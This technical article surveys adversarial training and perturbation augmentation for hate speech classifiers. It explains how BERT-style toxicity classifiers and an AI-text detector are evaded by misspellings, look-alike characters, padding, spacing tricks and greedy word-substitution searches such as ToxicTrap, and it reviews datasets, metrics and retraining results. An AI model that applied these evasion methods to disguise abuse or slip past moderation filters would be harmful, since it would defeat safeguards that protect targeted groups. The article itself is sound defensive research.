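# Adversarial training and perturbation augmentation for hate speech classifiers

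## How hate speech classifiers are fooled, and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training and perturbation augmentation are two methods for making hate speech classifiers harder to evade. A hate speech classifier is a program that labels a text as hateful or not, after learning from many texts that people have labelled. Websites use these classifiers because moderators cannot read everything. The discussion pages of English Wikipedia alone held 63 million comments when Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) studied personal attacks there in *Ex Machina*. People who want to post abuse have a reason to disguise it, and experiments since 2017 have found that very simple disguises work.

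Both methods add disguised texts, with their correct labels, to the training examples. In perturbation augmentation, a program alters training texts by fixed rules, without consulting the classifier. In adversarial training, a program or a person looks for texts the classifier does badly on, and the developers train the classifier on them. A perturbation is a small change to a text that does not change its meaning or correct label. An adversarial example is a text, altered or newly written, that a classifier gets wrong and a person gets right.

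### Scores, thresholds and errors

Hate speech classifiers are a type of toxicity classifier. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon et al., 2019) defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a conversation. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2020) defines hate speech more narrowly, as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one.

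A toxicity classifier takes in a text and usually puts out a score between 0 and 1. The score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold and flags every text above it. A lower threshold catches more toxic texts and also flags more harmless ones. Suppose a classifier goes through 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
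| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not toxic | 40 | 860 | 900 |

The 40 harmless comments it flagged are false positives, and the 20 toxic ones it missed are false negatives. Recall is the share of toxic comments it caught, 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that were toxic, 80 of 120, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. Accuracy is 94%, but that means little because a program that flagged nothing would score 90%.

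Attacks made up only about 1% of the Wikipedia comments studied by Wulczyn and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.425, their classifier had a precision and a recall of 0.63 each. It flagged only about three harmless comments in every thousand, but because attacks were so rare, more than a third of the comments it flagged were harmless.

Measured robustness also depends on the threshold. If retraining raises all of a classifier's scores, the classifier will catch more disguised abuse at the old threshold, but developers could have achieved the same gain by lowering the threshold instead. Many studies therefore also report AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

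### Altered spelling, swapped words, indirect hate

Altering a word's spelling can fool a classifier while leaving the text readable. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) gives the example of "shut up" turned into "s*ut up". This works because a classifier splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. One changed character can turn a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments with quite different numbers.

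Writers can also disguise toxic comments using ordinary words, either by adding harmless phrases or by replacing one word with another. Harmless phrases dilute the signs of toxicity without removing them. Kurita and colleagues found that this padding reduced the recall of a classifier built on BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, from 0.91 to 0.88, while misspelling reduced it to 0.61. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) replaced "idiot" in "The village idiot" with a different insult, and a classifier's toxicity score dropped from 93% to less than 0.1%.

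Indirect hate needs no alteration, because the writer composes a new text without the words that classifiers associate with abuse. One example from *HateCheck* is "I'd rather die than date [group]". Some indirect hate is friendly in tone, such as praise that credits a group with a single natural talent. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) call indirect hate "animosity" and note that annotators disagree about it more than about open abuse. This disagreement makes the definition of an adversarial example harder to apply, because the definition assumes that people label the text correctly.

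Classifiers also flag harmless text by mistake. Certain words, including the names of the groups that hate speech targets, often appear in hateful training examples, and a classifier that relies on those words will flag harmless uses of them. Vidgen and colleagues cite a classifier built to detect prejudice against East Asians, where 29% of the errors came from vocabulary that hateful and harmless texts shared. A remedy that only makes a classifier more likely to flag suspicious words would add to these errors.

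### What the attacker knows

Most people who post comments know nothing about the model except which posts get flagged. Kurita and colleagues imitated this situation. They used a public collection of labelled comments to guess which words would lead a classifier to flag a comment, without using the classifier they meant to fool.

An attacker who can see the classifier's scores has an advantage, because they can change the text, check the new score and keep any change that lowers it. Against one classifier, Bespalov and colleagues needed about 48 such queries per text on average. Attacks that don't need access to the model's internals are called black-box attacks.

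In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A program can use them to compute the gradient, which estimates how much each small change to the input would raise the model's error. Roth, Gao and colleagues point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) that one backward pass through the model is enough to rank all the candidate changes. The ranking is approximate because it treats the error as a linear function of the input and each change as independent of the others.

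Keeping a classifier's weights secret gives limited protection. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that image classifiers with different designs and training data often misclassify the same adversarial examples. Developers have access to their own weights, so they can train against a better-informed attacker than they expect to meet.

### The worst-case objective

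Ordinary training adjusts the weights, written θ, to make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y of a text x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker into this formula. Let S(x) be the set of allowed versions of x. The goal is then to choose θ so as to minimise

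> E [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

where E is the average over texts and their labels. The inner part, the maximum, is the attack: find the allowed version x′ on which the model does worst. The outer part is the training: change the weights so that even this version has a low loss. The label y stays the same throughout.

Suppose a classifier gives toxicity scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to "shut up" and two allowed alterations of it. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, here "toxic", so the losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. Worst-case training tries to reduce the largest loss, 1.61, while training on versions drawn at random tries to reduce the average, 0.74.

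If the worst-case loss is small enough for every text, no change in S(x) can fool the model, but changes outside S(x) still might. For images, Mądry and colleagues let S contain every change that keeps each pixel within a small distance of its old value. Text has no such natural distance. Changing one letter can produce a different word, and replacing "hate" with "love" reverses the meaning of a sentence, so developers have to decide which edits count as harmless. Label-changing edits fall outside S(x), and the edited texts need their new labels if they are used for training.

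The training methods differ mainly in how they find x′:

- **Fixed rules.** A program swaps letters or inserts spaces without looking at the model. This is cheap, but many of the altered texts will be ones that the model already handles.
- **Search.** A program tries out edits and keeps those that raise the model's error. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library for such attacks, builds each one from four parts: a goal, a set of possible edits, constraints meant to preserve the meaning, and a search procedure. Bespalov and colleagues, for instance, change at most 10% of the words, require each replacement to be the same part of speech, and set a minimum similarity between the old and new sentences.
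- **Gradients.** A program shifts the numbers that represent the words in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The result need not correspond to any actual text.
- **People.** Annotators write texts to fool the current model, called the target model, and see at once whether they have succeeded. Here the formula fits only loosely, because a newly written text has no original x and nobody has listed the set S. Dynamic adversarial data collection repeats this in rounds, with a retrained model each time.

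Training on a worst-case x′ can protect a classifier from adversarial inputs much better than training on a random one. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two on images of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training on images with random pixel noise left the error between 86% and 90%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Random changes may work better for text, because there are far fewer readable misspellings of a word than ways to shift hundreds of pixels.

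In practice developers rarely train on the worst case alone, because the model also has to work on ordinary text. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a weighted sum:

> α × (loss on the clean text) + (1 − α) × (loss on the adversarial version)

They set α to 0.5 and did not try other values. They also generated new adversarial examples throughout training because the model kept changing. When developers instead add altered copies to the training set, the ratio of copies to originals has the same role as α.

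### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier gets wrong after an attack alters them. Bespalov and colleagues compute it only on toxic texts that the classifier detects before the attack, since an attacker has no need to alter a text that the classifier already misses.

Attack success rate can make a weak classifier look robust. If the invented classifier from earlier catches 80% of toxic texts and an attack succeeds on 70% of those, its recall falls to 24%. If a second classifier catches only 30% of toxic texts and the same attack succeeds on 20% of those, its recall also falls to 24%. The second classifier looks far more robust by attack success rate, yet it catches no more toxic texts under attack and performs much worse on ordinary text. Recall under attack, which equals recall × (1 − attack success rate), puts the two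 on the same scale. Clean accuracy, meaning performance on unaltered text by whichever metric a study uses, must be reported alongside it, because a program that flags every text has perfect recall and an attack success rate of zero.

An attack that fools the classifier may also have removed the toxicity. In one example from Bespalov and colleagues, a language model replaced an insult with "child". The classifier labeled the altered sentence non-toxic, arguably correctly, and training on that sentence as toxic would teach it a mistake. Kurita and colleagues checked for this by having ten readers rate the original and altered versions of 200 comments. They found no statistically significant difference in perceived toxicity, though a sample of that size could miss a modest one.

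An attack's success rate measures a classifier's robustness to that attack only. A classifier may resist the kinds of alteration it was trained on and still fail against an unseen attack, which uses a kind absent from its training.

### The main datasets

Much of the research uses comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten people label each of 115,737 comments. Only 0.9% of comments in a random sample were attacks, so they added comments that blocked users had made around the time moderators blocked them, and 16.9% of those were attacks. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, later released a larger Wikipedia dataset of 159,000 training comments for a 2018 competition.

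The name "Jigsaw" also refers to a 2019 set of nearly two million comments, and studies sometimes confuse the two sets. The 2019 comments come from English-language news sites, as *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes, but Kurita and colleagues list them as Wikipedia text. Bespalov and colleagues also call their Jigsaw data Wikipedia comments, but their 1.48 million training texts fit only the size of the news set.

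*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Davidson tweets, a set of 24,802 tweets found by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon. Annotators labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither, and only 5% were labeled hate speech. A classifier trained on these tweets in the same paper had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on the hate speech class was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61.

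*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) covers indirect hate. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups generated by the language model GPT-3, half of them toxic and 98.2% free of slurs and profanity. A statement counts as toxic if the examples in its prompt were toxic. People checked a test set of 792 statements.

HateCheck is a test suite rather than a training set. Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff members of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 tests, each checking one ability. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, five of them each with a different kind of altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless texts that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". After five annotators checked every text, 3,728 remained, 2,563 of them hateful. A later version,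 *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), covers ten languages.

Because 69% of the texts are hateful, a program that flagged everything would get 69% right. Two classifiers built on BERT did worse, at 63% and 60%, while Perspective, Jigsaw's public scoring service, reached 77% in December 2020. Results on the separate tests are more informative than these overall scores. Perspective recognised 98.6% of plain statements of hatred but only 68.2% of hateful texts with digits or symbols in place of letters, and it correctly labelled as not hateful only 3.8% of negated sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die". Röttger and colleagues warn against reading too much into a good result, since passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness.

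## Training on text altered by fixed rules

Perturbation augmentation takes less computation than any other way of training a classifier on disguised text. The program that alters the texts does not use the classifier, so one altered set can be used to train any number of models.

### Making the altered copies

Developers usually draw up a list of words for the program to alter, rather than having it pick words at random, because someone disguising abuse will disguise the abusive words. Kurita and colleagues made their list from the 2019 Jigsaw comments. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives every word a weight and adds the weights up, and kept the 50,000 words with the highest weights for "toxic", headed by "idiot". The list also included words that are only sometimes insults, such as "clown" and "garbage", and it missed some plainly toxic ones.

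Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, combined four sources. They took published lists of bad words, and added words that Perspective rates as toxic on their own. They also measured how much each word w contributes to the toxicity of the texts it appears in:

> E(w) = average, over all texts t that contain w, of [ s(t) − s(t without w) ]

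Here s is Perspective's score, and they added every word with E(w) above zero to the list. If deleting "clown" lowered the scores of two comments by 0.3 and 0.1 and raised the score of a third by 0.1, E would be 0.1 and "clown" would be added. Finally, they calculated the ratio of how often a word and the toxic label occur together to how often they would by chance, p(w, toxic) / (p(w) × p(toxic)), and added the words with unusually high ratios. These include words that are not abusive but that a classifier may rely on.

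Next the program picks an operation. For each listed word, Kurita and colleagues chose at random among three:

- Scrambling keeps the first and last letters and shuffles the others in groups of three, so "stupid" might become "sutpid".
- Look-alike substitution gives each letter a 20% chance of being swapped for a similar character, such as a Greek alpha for an "a".
- Near-miss spelling replaces the word with the closest different entry in a vocabulary, counting how many letters one would have to insert, delete or change. "Weirdo" became "weirdos".

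Another operation pads the comment without changing the toxic words. The program repeats a run of harmless words from the comment at the end, so "read the guide, you fool" becomes "read the guide, you fool read the guide". Kang and colleagues used nine operations, including deleted or repeated letters, asterisks, abbreviations, and an opening claim to be an expert, which they aimed at large language models.

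The altered copy keeps the label of the original. This is safe only if readers still understand the text the same way, so Kurita and colleagues checked this on 200 comments. No reader saw both versions of a comment, and readers judged the original more toxic than the altered version only 14% of the time. Kang and colleagues had three students rate how well 50 texts for each operation kept their meaning, and the average rating was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

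Harmless training texts need altering too. If only toxic texts contain odd spellings, the classifier can learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of toxicity, and it will then flag harmless texts that are misspelled. Kang and colleagues altered both kinds of text for this reason.

Developers mix altered texts into the training data in different ways. Some add one altered copy of every text, which doubles the training set. Kurita and colleagues instead altered the training comments themselves. Others alter texts afresh during training, so the model rarely sees the same misspelling twice.

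### Why one letter makes such a difference

BERT and similar models split text using a fixed vocabulary of word pieces compiled from ordinary writing. A common word usually has its own piece, while an unfamiliar string is split into shorter ones. For example, "stupid" might be a single piece, while "sutpid" becomes something like "su", "tp" and "id". The model learned its numerical representations of those shorter pieces from the text where they normally occur, which is unrelated to the meaning of "stupid".

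Look-alike characters show the effect clearly because readers can hardly tell them from the originals. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested them on a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of the texts escape detection, and replacing 20% let 41% escape. The paper attributes this to the substitutions turning common pieces of text into rare or unknown ones, which the detector has learned little about.

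Tokenisation also limits what a model can learn from augmentation. Swapping two letters is a single operation to a person, but it changes the tokens of "stupid" and "ignorant" in unrelated ways. Kurita and colleagues point out that the model may therefore find no reliable pattern to generalise from. It largely has to learn misspellings one at a time.

Classifiers that use characters instead of words or word pieces are less affected by alterations, because they typically count short sequences of letters, many of which stay the same. Changing "ignorant" to "ignroant" preserves all the single letters, four of the seven pairs and two of the six triples. Older word-based classifiers are affected most, because they replace every word missing from their vocabulary with the same "unknown" symbol, whatever its spelling.

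The weakness persists in recent models. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), an ordinary RoBERTa classifier's F1 fell from about 97% on clean tweets to 81% after random character insertion at a 15% rate.

### Doubling the training set

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested how much augmentation helps classifiers detect altered hateful text. They rebuilt seven classifiers from earlier papers, two character-based and five word-based, and altered the hateful texts in each test set in six ways. For each alteration, they then added an altered copy of every training text, hateful or not, and retrained the classifiers. The table gives F1 on the hateful class for two of these classifiers. The character model is a logistic regression trained on Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, with an F1 of 0.75 on unaltered text. The word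 model is an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order, trained on about 16,000 tweets, with an F1 of 0.70 on unaltered text.

| Alteration | Character model, before retraining | Character model, after | Word model, before retraining | Word model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Numbers for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces inserted in words | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
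| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Words from non-hateful texts added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Retraining worked best where the alteration was most predictable. In six of the seven classifiers, F1 after retraining was higher for number substitution than for letter swaps. The number-for-letter rule gives each word exactly one altered form, so a single altered copy of the training set adds that form to the model's vocabulary. Letter swaps are random, so a word can have many altered forms. Swapping two inner letters of "ignorant" can produce 14 different misspellings, and one altered copy contains only one of them for each time the word occurs.

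Removing every space from a comment turns it into one unknown word for a word model, so retraining on comments altered this way helps only if somebody later posts exactly the same comment. The same retraining restored all of the F1 that the character model had lost.

Added words pose a different problem because they leave the hateful words intact. Retraining mostly solved it, since the model learns from the altered copies that common words appear in both hateful and harmless texts. On the Davidson tweets, however, retraining lowered the F1 of a word-based logistic regression against added non-hateful words from 0.45 to 0.30. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance of the data. Only about 5% of those tweets are hateful, so most of the added words went into non-hateful tweets, and the model learned to treat them as signs of harmless text.

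Some of these figures rest on little data. One of the tweet collections contains only 414 hateful tweets, and the classifier trained on it scored higher on number-altered text after retraining (0.76) than it originally did on clean text (0.69). Differences of a few points on this collection could easily be due to chance.

The attack in the paper's title removes all the spaces and adds the word "love". It cut the F1 of every word model to 0.01 or less and that of the two character models from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. The researchers did not test retraining against this combination. They concluded more generally that a hateful message stays hateful when friendly words are added, but a classifier weighs the friendly words against the hateful ones. They recommended augmentation against added words, but for altered spelling they trusted character models more. Stripping the spaces from both training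 and test text made those models immune to attacks that change the spacing and lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

### BERT on comments and tweets

Kurita and colleagues tested BERT and reported scores for their retrained models on unaltered text, neither of which Gröndahl and colleagues did. They used the 2018 Jigsaw comments and OffensEval, a set of about 13,000 training tweets and 860 test tweets, a third of them offensive. Their four classifiers were a logistic regression, two LSTMs and BERT. One LSTM used word representations from fastText, which builds them partly from fragments of words, and the other used representations from ELMo, which builds them from characters and the surrounding sentence.

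The table gives each classifier's recall on toxic texts. "Altered" means the texts were both misspelled and padded, and the last column for each dataset shows recall after training on texts altered in the same way.

| Classifier | Jigsaw, clean | Jigsaw, altered | Jigsaw, altered, after training | OffensEval, clean | OffensEval, altered | OffensEval, altered, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
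| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.344 | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.246 | 0.408 |
| fastText | 0.902 | 0.485 | 0.643 | 0.633 | 0.350 | 0.540 |
| ELMo | 0.887 | 0.569 | 0.696 | 0.596 | 0.350 | 0.579 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.604 | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.342 | 0.446 |

Training on altered text helped every classifier. On Jigsaw, BERT recovered about half of the recall it had lost. The classifiers that the alterations hurt most before this training also tended to do badly after it. Kurita and colleagues conclude from this that augmentation needs a robust representation of words to build on.

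The gain in recall overstates the improvement, however. BERT's F1 on altered Jigsaw comments rose only from 0.596 to 0.614, against 0.685 on clean text. Precision, calculated from F1 and recall, fell from about 0.59 to 0.51, so the retrained classifier caught more toxic comments partly by flagging more comments of every kind. Lowering the threshold would have achieved some of the improvement without retraining, but not all of it, because AUC also rose, from 0.901 to 0.940, against 0.974 on clean text.

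Misspelling, which had reduced BERT's recall far more than padding had, was also harder to train against. Training on padding alone brought recall on Jigsaw back to 0.904. Training on misspelling alone raised recall only from 0.608 to 0.697, and F1 fell from 0.600 to 0.588. Training on misspelling worked better on the tweets, where it raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.618.

The retrained BERT also did somewhat worse on unaltered text. Its F1 fell from 0.685 to 0.653 on Jigsaw comments, a relative loss of 4.6%, and from 0.730 to 0.685 on OffensEval tweets, a relative loss of 6.2%. Recall on Jigsaw barely changed (0.914 to 0.904), so most of the loss there was in precision, which means the model flagged more harmless comments. The OffensEval loss can't be broken down this way because the paper gives two contradictory figures for recall.

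Kurita and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the noise. The classification threshold may also have contributed. They set it to maximise F1 on the training set, which for the retrained model consisted of altered text, so it may have been wrong for clean text. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell by only 0.6% on clean Jigsaw comments, which fits that explanation. Resetting the threshold on clean comments might recover some of the lost F1, but nobody tested this.

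### Guessing the attacker's word list

Kurita and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. The first is that the defender has to know the attack in advance, including which words the attacker will disguise. Their training and test noise followed the same rules and used the same list of 50,000 words, so their results are close to a best case. A real attacker can easily change the list. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes social media users doing this in response to filters, with new coded terms and deliberate misspellings.

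Predicting how people misspell words is also difficult. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) compares machine-made misspellings of offensive words with those that people had posted. Only 51.6% of the misspellings made by TextBugger, an attack program known for imitating human typing errors, had been used by at least 50 different commenters on Reddit, and only 7.1% appeared in a collection of more than 34 million comments on news sites. According to the paper, people's misspellings follow no fixed rules and often depend on context. Much of a classifier's training on rule-made copies therefore goes to spellings that hardly anyone uses, and the classifier misses some that people do use. Kang and colleagues also found that a BERT model trained on one kind of alteration often did little better than chance on another.

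The other objection is that a model may overfit, memorising the particular altered forms in its training data without getting better at reading altered text in general. The evidence offered for this is the fall in clean F1, which is suggestive at best because of the question about the threshold.

To avoid depending on a word list, Kurita and colleagues built a denoising encoder, a separate network trained to predict the original words of a sentence in which 70% of the words have been altered. It works from characters but also uses the rest of the sentence, because some disguises are real words. For example, "duck" can stand in for a swear word or mean the bird. They trained the encoder on general web text as well as comments, then fed its output to an LSTM classifier. This method still requires knowing which kinds of spelling change to expect. They consider that less demanding than relying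 on a word list, since only a limited number of changes leave a word readable.

When the classifier itself was not trained on augmented data, the denoising model had modestly higher recall than BERT on misspelled Jigsaw comments (0.642 to 0.608). With padding, BERT had higher recall (0.882 to 0.810). After both models had trained on the combined noise, BERT scored higher on Jigsaw (0.765 to 0.733) but lower on OffensEval (0.446 to 0.596).

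Because the two models failed on different texts, the researchers averaged their predicted probabilities. When trained with augmentation, this ensemble reached a recall of 0.799 on altered Jigsaw comments and an F1 of 0.628, the best of any system they tried. It was also the best on the altered tweets, with a recall of 0.604. It still missed about a fifth of the toxic comments and two fifths of the offensive tweets, and a website using it would have to run two models on every post.

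### Korean and Polish

Rules have to suit the writing system. Korean writing groups letters into square syllable blocks, which gives writers many ways to alter a word and keep it recognisable to Korean readers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, collected altered reviews from sites such as Google Maps and derived five kinds of rules: changes that keep the sound, changes that keep the look, switches to another script or language, reordered syllables or spacing, and inserted symbols. Rough English equivalents of the first two are "krazy kat" and "h@te sp33ch". The team applied two to four kinds at once to 2,294 pairs of sentences. Each pair had a toxic sentence and a neutral counterpart, and both were altered in the same way.

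The gains were far larger than in English. When trained on ordinary sentences, XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, had an F1 of 95.1% on ordinary text but only 53.7% on altered text. When trained on altered sentences instead, it reached 89.6% on altered text and 96.3% on ordinary text. Two other models also improved on altered text with no loss on ordinary text. Adding the unaltered sentences to the training data made little difference.

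So the drawback that Kurita and colleagues measured does not always occur, and a difference between the experiments may explain why. The Korean data contain equal numbers of toxic and neutral sentences, altered in the same ways, so an odd spelling does not help predict the label. Kurita and colleagues misspelled only words from a toxic list, which appear more often in toxic comments, so their model could have learned to treat misspelling as a sign of toxicity.

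Lee and colleagues also checked that people could read the altered text. Three Korean speakers restored 500 sentences to normal spelling and scored 82 out of 100 on a measure of character overlap with the originals, while a language model trained for the task scored 36. The classifiers' test sentences were altered by the same rules as their training sentences. The researchers collected 144 genuine altered reviews but used them only to test language models on restoring text, so the classifiers' accuracy on genuine alterations is unknown.

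Results in Polish are less encouraging. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a company's classifier for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. During training, a program added look-alike characters and typing errors, replaced letters with numbers, and stripped Polish accent marks. The researchers compared three pre-trained models with and without this augmentation on 520 harmful requests written for chatbots. F1, averaged over the five categories, rose from 0.601 to 0.611 for one model and from 0.158 to 0.211 for another, but fell from 0.282 to 0.269 for the third. These figures are weak evidence about disguised spelling, since the requests were not misspelled. They are also noisy, because one category had only four positive examples and the researchers chose the thresholds on the test set.

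The same project tried undoing alterations before the text reaches the classifier. The Polish clean-up program replaces look-alike characters, rejoins spaced-out words, collapses repeated letters and converts numbers to letters, leaving web addresses and genuine numbers alone. Gröndahl and colleagues had already noted that a simple program could turn numbers back into letters, and *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (2022) reports that two text-cleaning rules were effective against five of ten common kinds of alteration.

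Cleaning the text before classification needs no retraining, and it worked well on the alterations it was written for. The finished classifier had an average F1 of 0.496 on the unaltered requests and 0.405 across six kinds of alteration, which cleaning raised to 0.473. After cleaning, look-alike characters no longer had any effect. Repeated letters, which the training augmentation had not included, lowered F1 the most, to 0.296, and cleaning recovered most of the loss (0.476). Górski and colleagues call the test "a partly closed loop" because the program was reversing alterations that they had made themselves. A new kind of alteration would get past the cleaning rules until a developer wrote a rule for it.

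## Training on examples found by searching for errors

A search program, unlike fixed rules, keeps only the altered texts that the classifier gets wrong. Bespalov and colleagues built one called ToxicTrap to attack toxicity classifiers, then retrained the classifiers on the texts it found.

### How ToxicTrap finds an error

ToxicTrap starts from a toxic text that the classifier labels correctly and looks for an altered version that the classifier labels benign, meaning harmless. If the classifier only decides between toxic and benign, the program has to push one score past the threshold. Multilabel classifiers complicate the goal because they score several kinds of toxicity separately. One of the classifiers in the experiments, trained on Jigsaw comments, has six labels: benign, obscene, identity attack, insult, threat and sexually explicit. Hiding an insult is useless if the classifier still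 flags the comment as a threat, so ToxicTrap requires a benign score above 0.5 and a score below 0.5 on every toxic label. It measures progress towards this goal as

> s(benign) + sum over the toxic labels t of [ 1 − s(t) ]

where s is the classifier's score for a label. Suppose a comment scores 0.2 for benign, 0.9 for insult, 0.6 for threat and 0 for the other three labels. The total is 3.7 out of a possible 6. An edit that lowers the insult score to 0.3 and raises the benign score to 0.4 brings the total to 4.5. The threat score is still too high, so the program keeps the edit and goes on to another word.

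ToxicTrap can insert, delete or swap letters, substitute look-alike characters, or replace a word with one of its 20 nearest neighbours. The neighbours come from GloVe, a set of numerical word representations, adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. Bespalov and colleagues also tried substitutes from WordNet, a database of synonyms, and from BERT, which can predict missing words in a sentence.

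To preserve meaning, ToxicTrap places limits on part of speech and on the share of words changed (10%), and requires a similarity of at least 0.84 between the old and new texts. A separate model computes this similarity by converting each text to a vector and comparing the directions of the two vectors. The 10% limit is looser for short texts. Successful attacks on tweets changed 19% of the words on average, presumably because changing one word in a five-word tweet already changes 20%.

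Trying every combination of changes is impossible. Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a text with N words and M substitutes for each has (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions. For 20 words and 20 substitutes, that is about 3 × 10^26. Even if no more than two words are changed, there are 76,400 versions, too many to try for every comment in a large dataset.

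ToxicTrap replaces the most influential words first. To find them, it swaps each word in turn for an "unknown" symbol and records how much the classifier's score changes. In "you are a complete clown", hiding "clown" might raise the benign score by 0.6 and hiding "complete" by 0.1. ToxicTrap then tries the substitutes for "clown", keeps the best one, and moves on to "complete" only if the classifier still labels the text toxic. This search is greedy because it never revisits a choice.

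Greedy search was nearly as effective as slower methods on Jigsaw comments. Against the classifier with a single toxic label, it succeeded on 99.3% of texts with about 48 queries each. Beam search, which develops several partly altered versions of a text at once, succeeded on 99.7% but needed 659 queries. The difference in success rate was much larger on the Davidson tweets, where greedy search succeeded on 72.2% and beam search on 90.1%.

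### Retraining the classifiers

Bespalov and colleagues retrain a classifier by adding each altered text that fools it to the training data, with the original text's label. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the losses on clean and altered texts, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for images. A variant combines examples from several attacks. After retraining, they run ToxicTrap again on the new model, so the test uses new examples built to fool that model.

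The table gives the results for examples from a single attack. F1 is the average over the classes, measured on unaltered text.

| Classifier | How the search ranks words | Attack success before | Attack success after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, three classes | Hiding each word | 72.2% | 11.2% | 0.730 | 0.738 |
| Tweets, three classes | Deleting each word | 71.5% | 22.0% | 0.730 | 0.740 |
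| Jigsaw, toxic or benign | Hiding each word | 99.3% | 60.3% | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Jigsaw, six labels | Hiding each word | 98.8% | 71.7% | 0.587 | 0.594 |

On tweets, retraining removed most of the attack's success without measurably lowering F1. The small rises in F1 could easily be due to chance, since the test set has only 145 hateful tweets. The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's two results tables are inconsistent about whether the final attack, which produced the 11.2% figure, hid words or deleted them. Both methods are greedy searches, and beam search had already found errors in the original tweet classifier that greedy search missed. A more thorough attack would therefore probably succeed more often against the retrained classifier too.

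The Jigsaw results are much weaker. Before retraining, the toxic-or-benign classifier detected about 60% of toxic test comments when not under attack and fewer than 1% under attack. If retraining left its recall on ordinary text roughly unchanged, it then detected about 24% under attack. After retraining, the attack needed an average of 104 queries instead of 48 and changed 13% of the words instead of 7%. This would hinder a person who has to post a comment to find out whether the classifier flags it, but hardly a program with unrestricted access to the scores.

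Two differences between the datasets may explain the gap. Jigsaw comments are longer than tweets, so the 10% limit allows more changes and more combinations of them. Toxic texts also make up about 83% of the training tweets but only 5% of the Jigsaw comments, so an attack on toxic texts can add proportionally far more examples to the tweet set.

Clean F1 stayed about the same on both datasets, whereas *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that adding adversarial texts lowered two classifiers' clean accuracy on Jigsaw data by 6 and 11 points.

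### Substitutes that remove the insult

Some of ToxicTrap's substitutes remove the toxicity, which makes the copied label wrong. In one tweet, the writer used a swear word to complain about a band's arena tour. BERT's substitute was "wild", and "some wild arena tour" is not toxic. A substitute from the GloVe neighbours was "lousy", which keeps the complaint but drops the swear word, so whether the tweet is still offensive depends on the definition.

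*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer examples of failed substitutions from ToxicTrap. In one comment "incompetent idiots" became "capable geeks", and in another "idiots" became "organisations" while "stupidity" became "achievements". A classifier trained on these comments labelled as toxic learns to flag praise. A valid substitution turned "imbecile" into "knucklehead".

The limits let such cases through because they measure meaning only indirectly. "Incompetent" and "capable" are both adjectives and appear in similar sentences, and changing one or two words of a long comment leaves most of it unchanged. Substitutes from BERT are riskier than those from the adjusted GloVe list because BERT predicts words that fit the sentence, whether or not they mean the same as the original.

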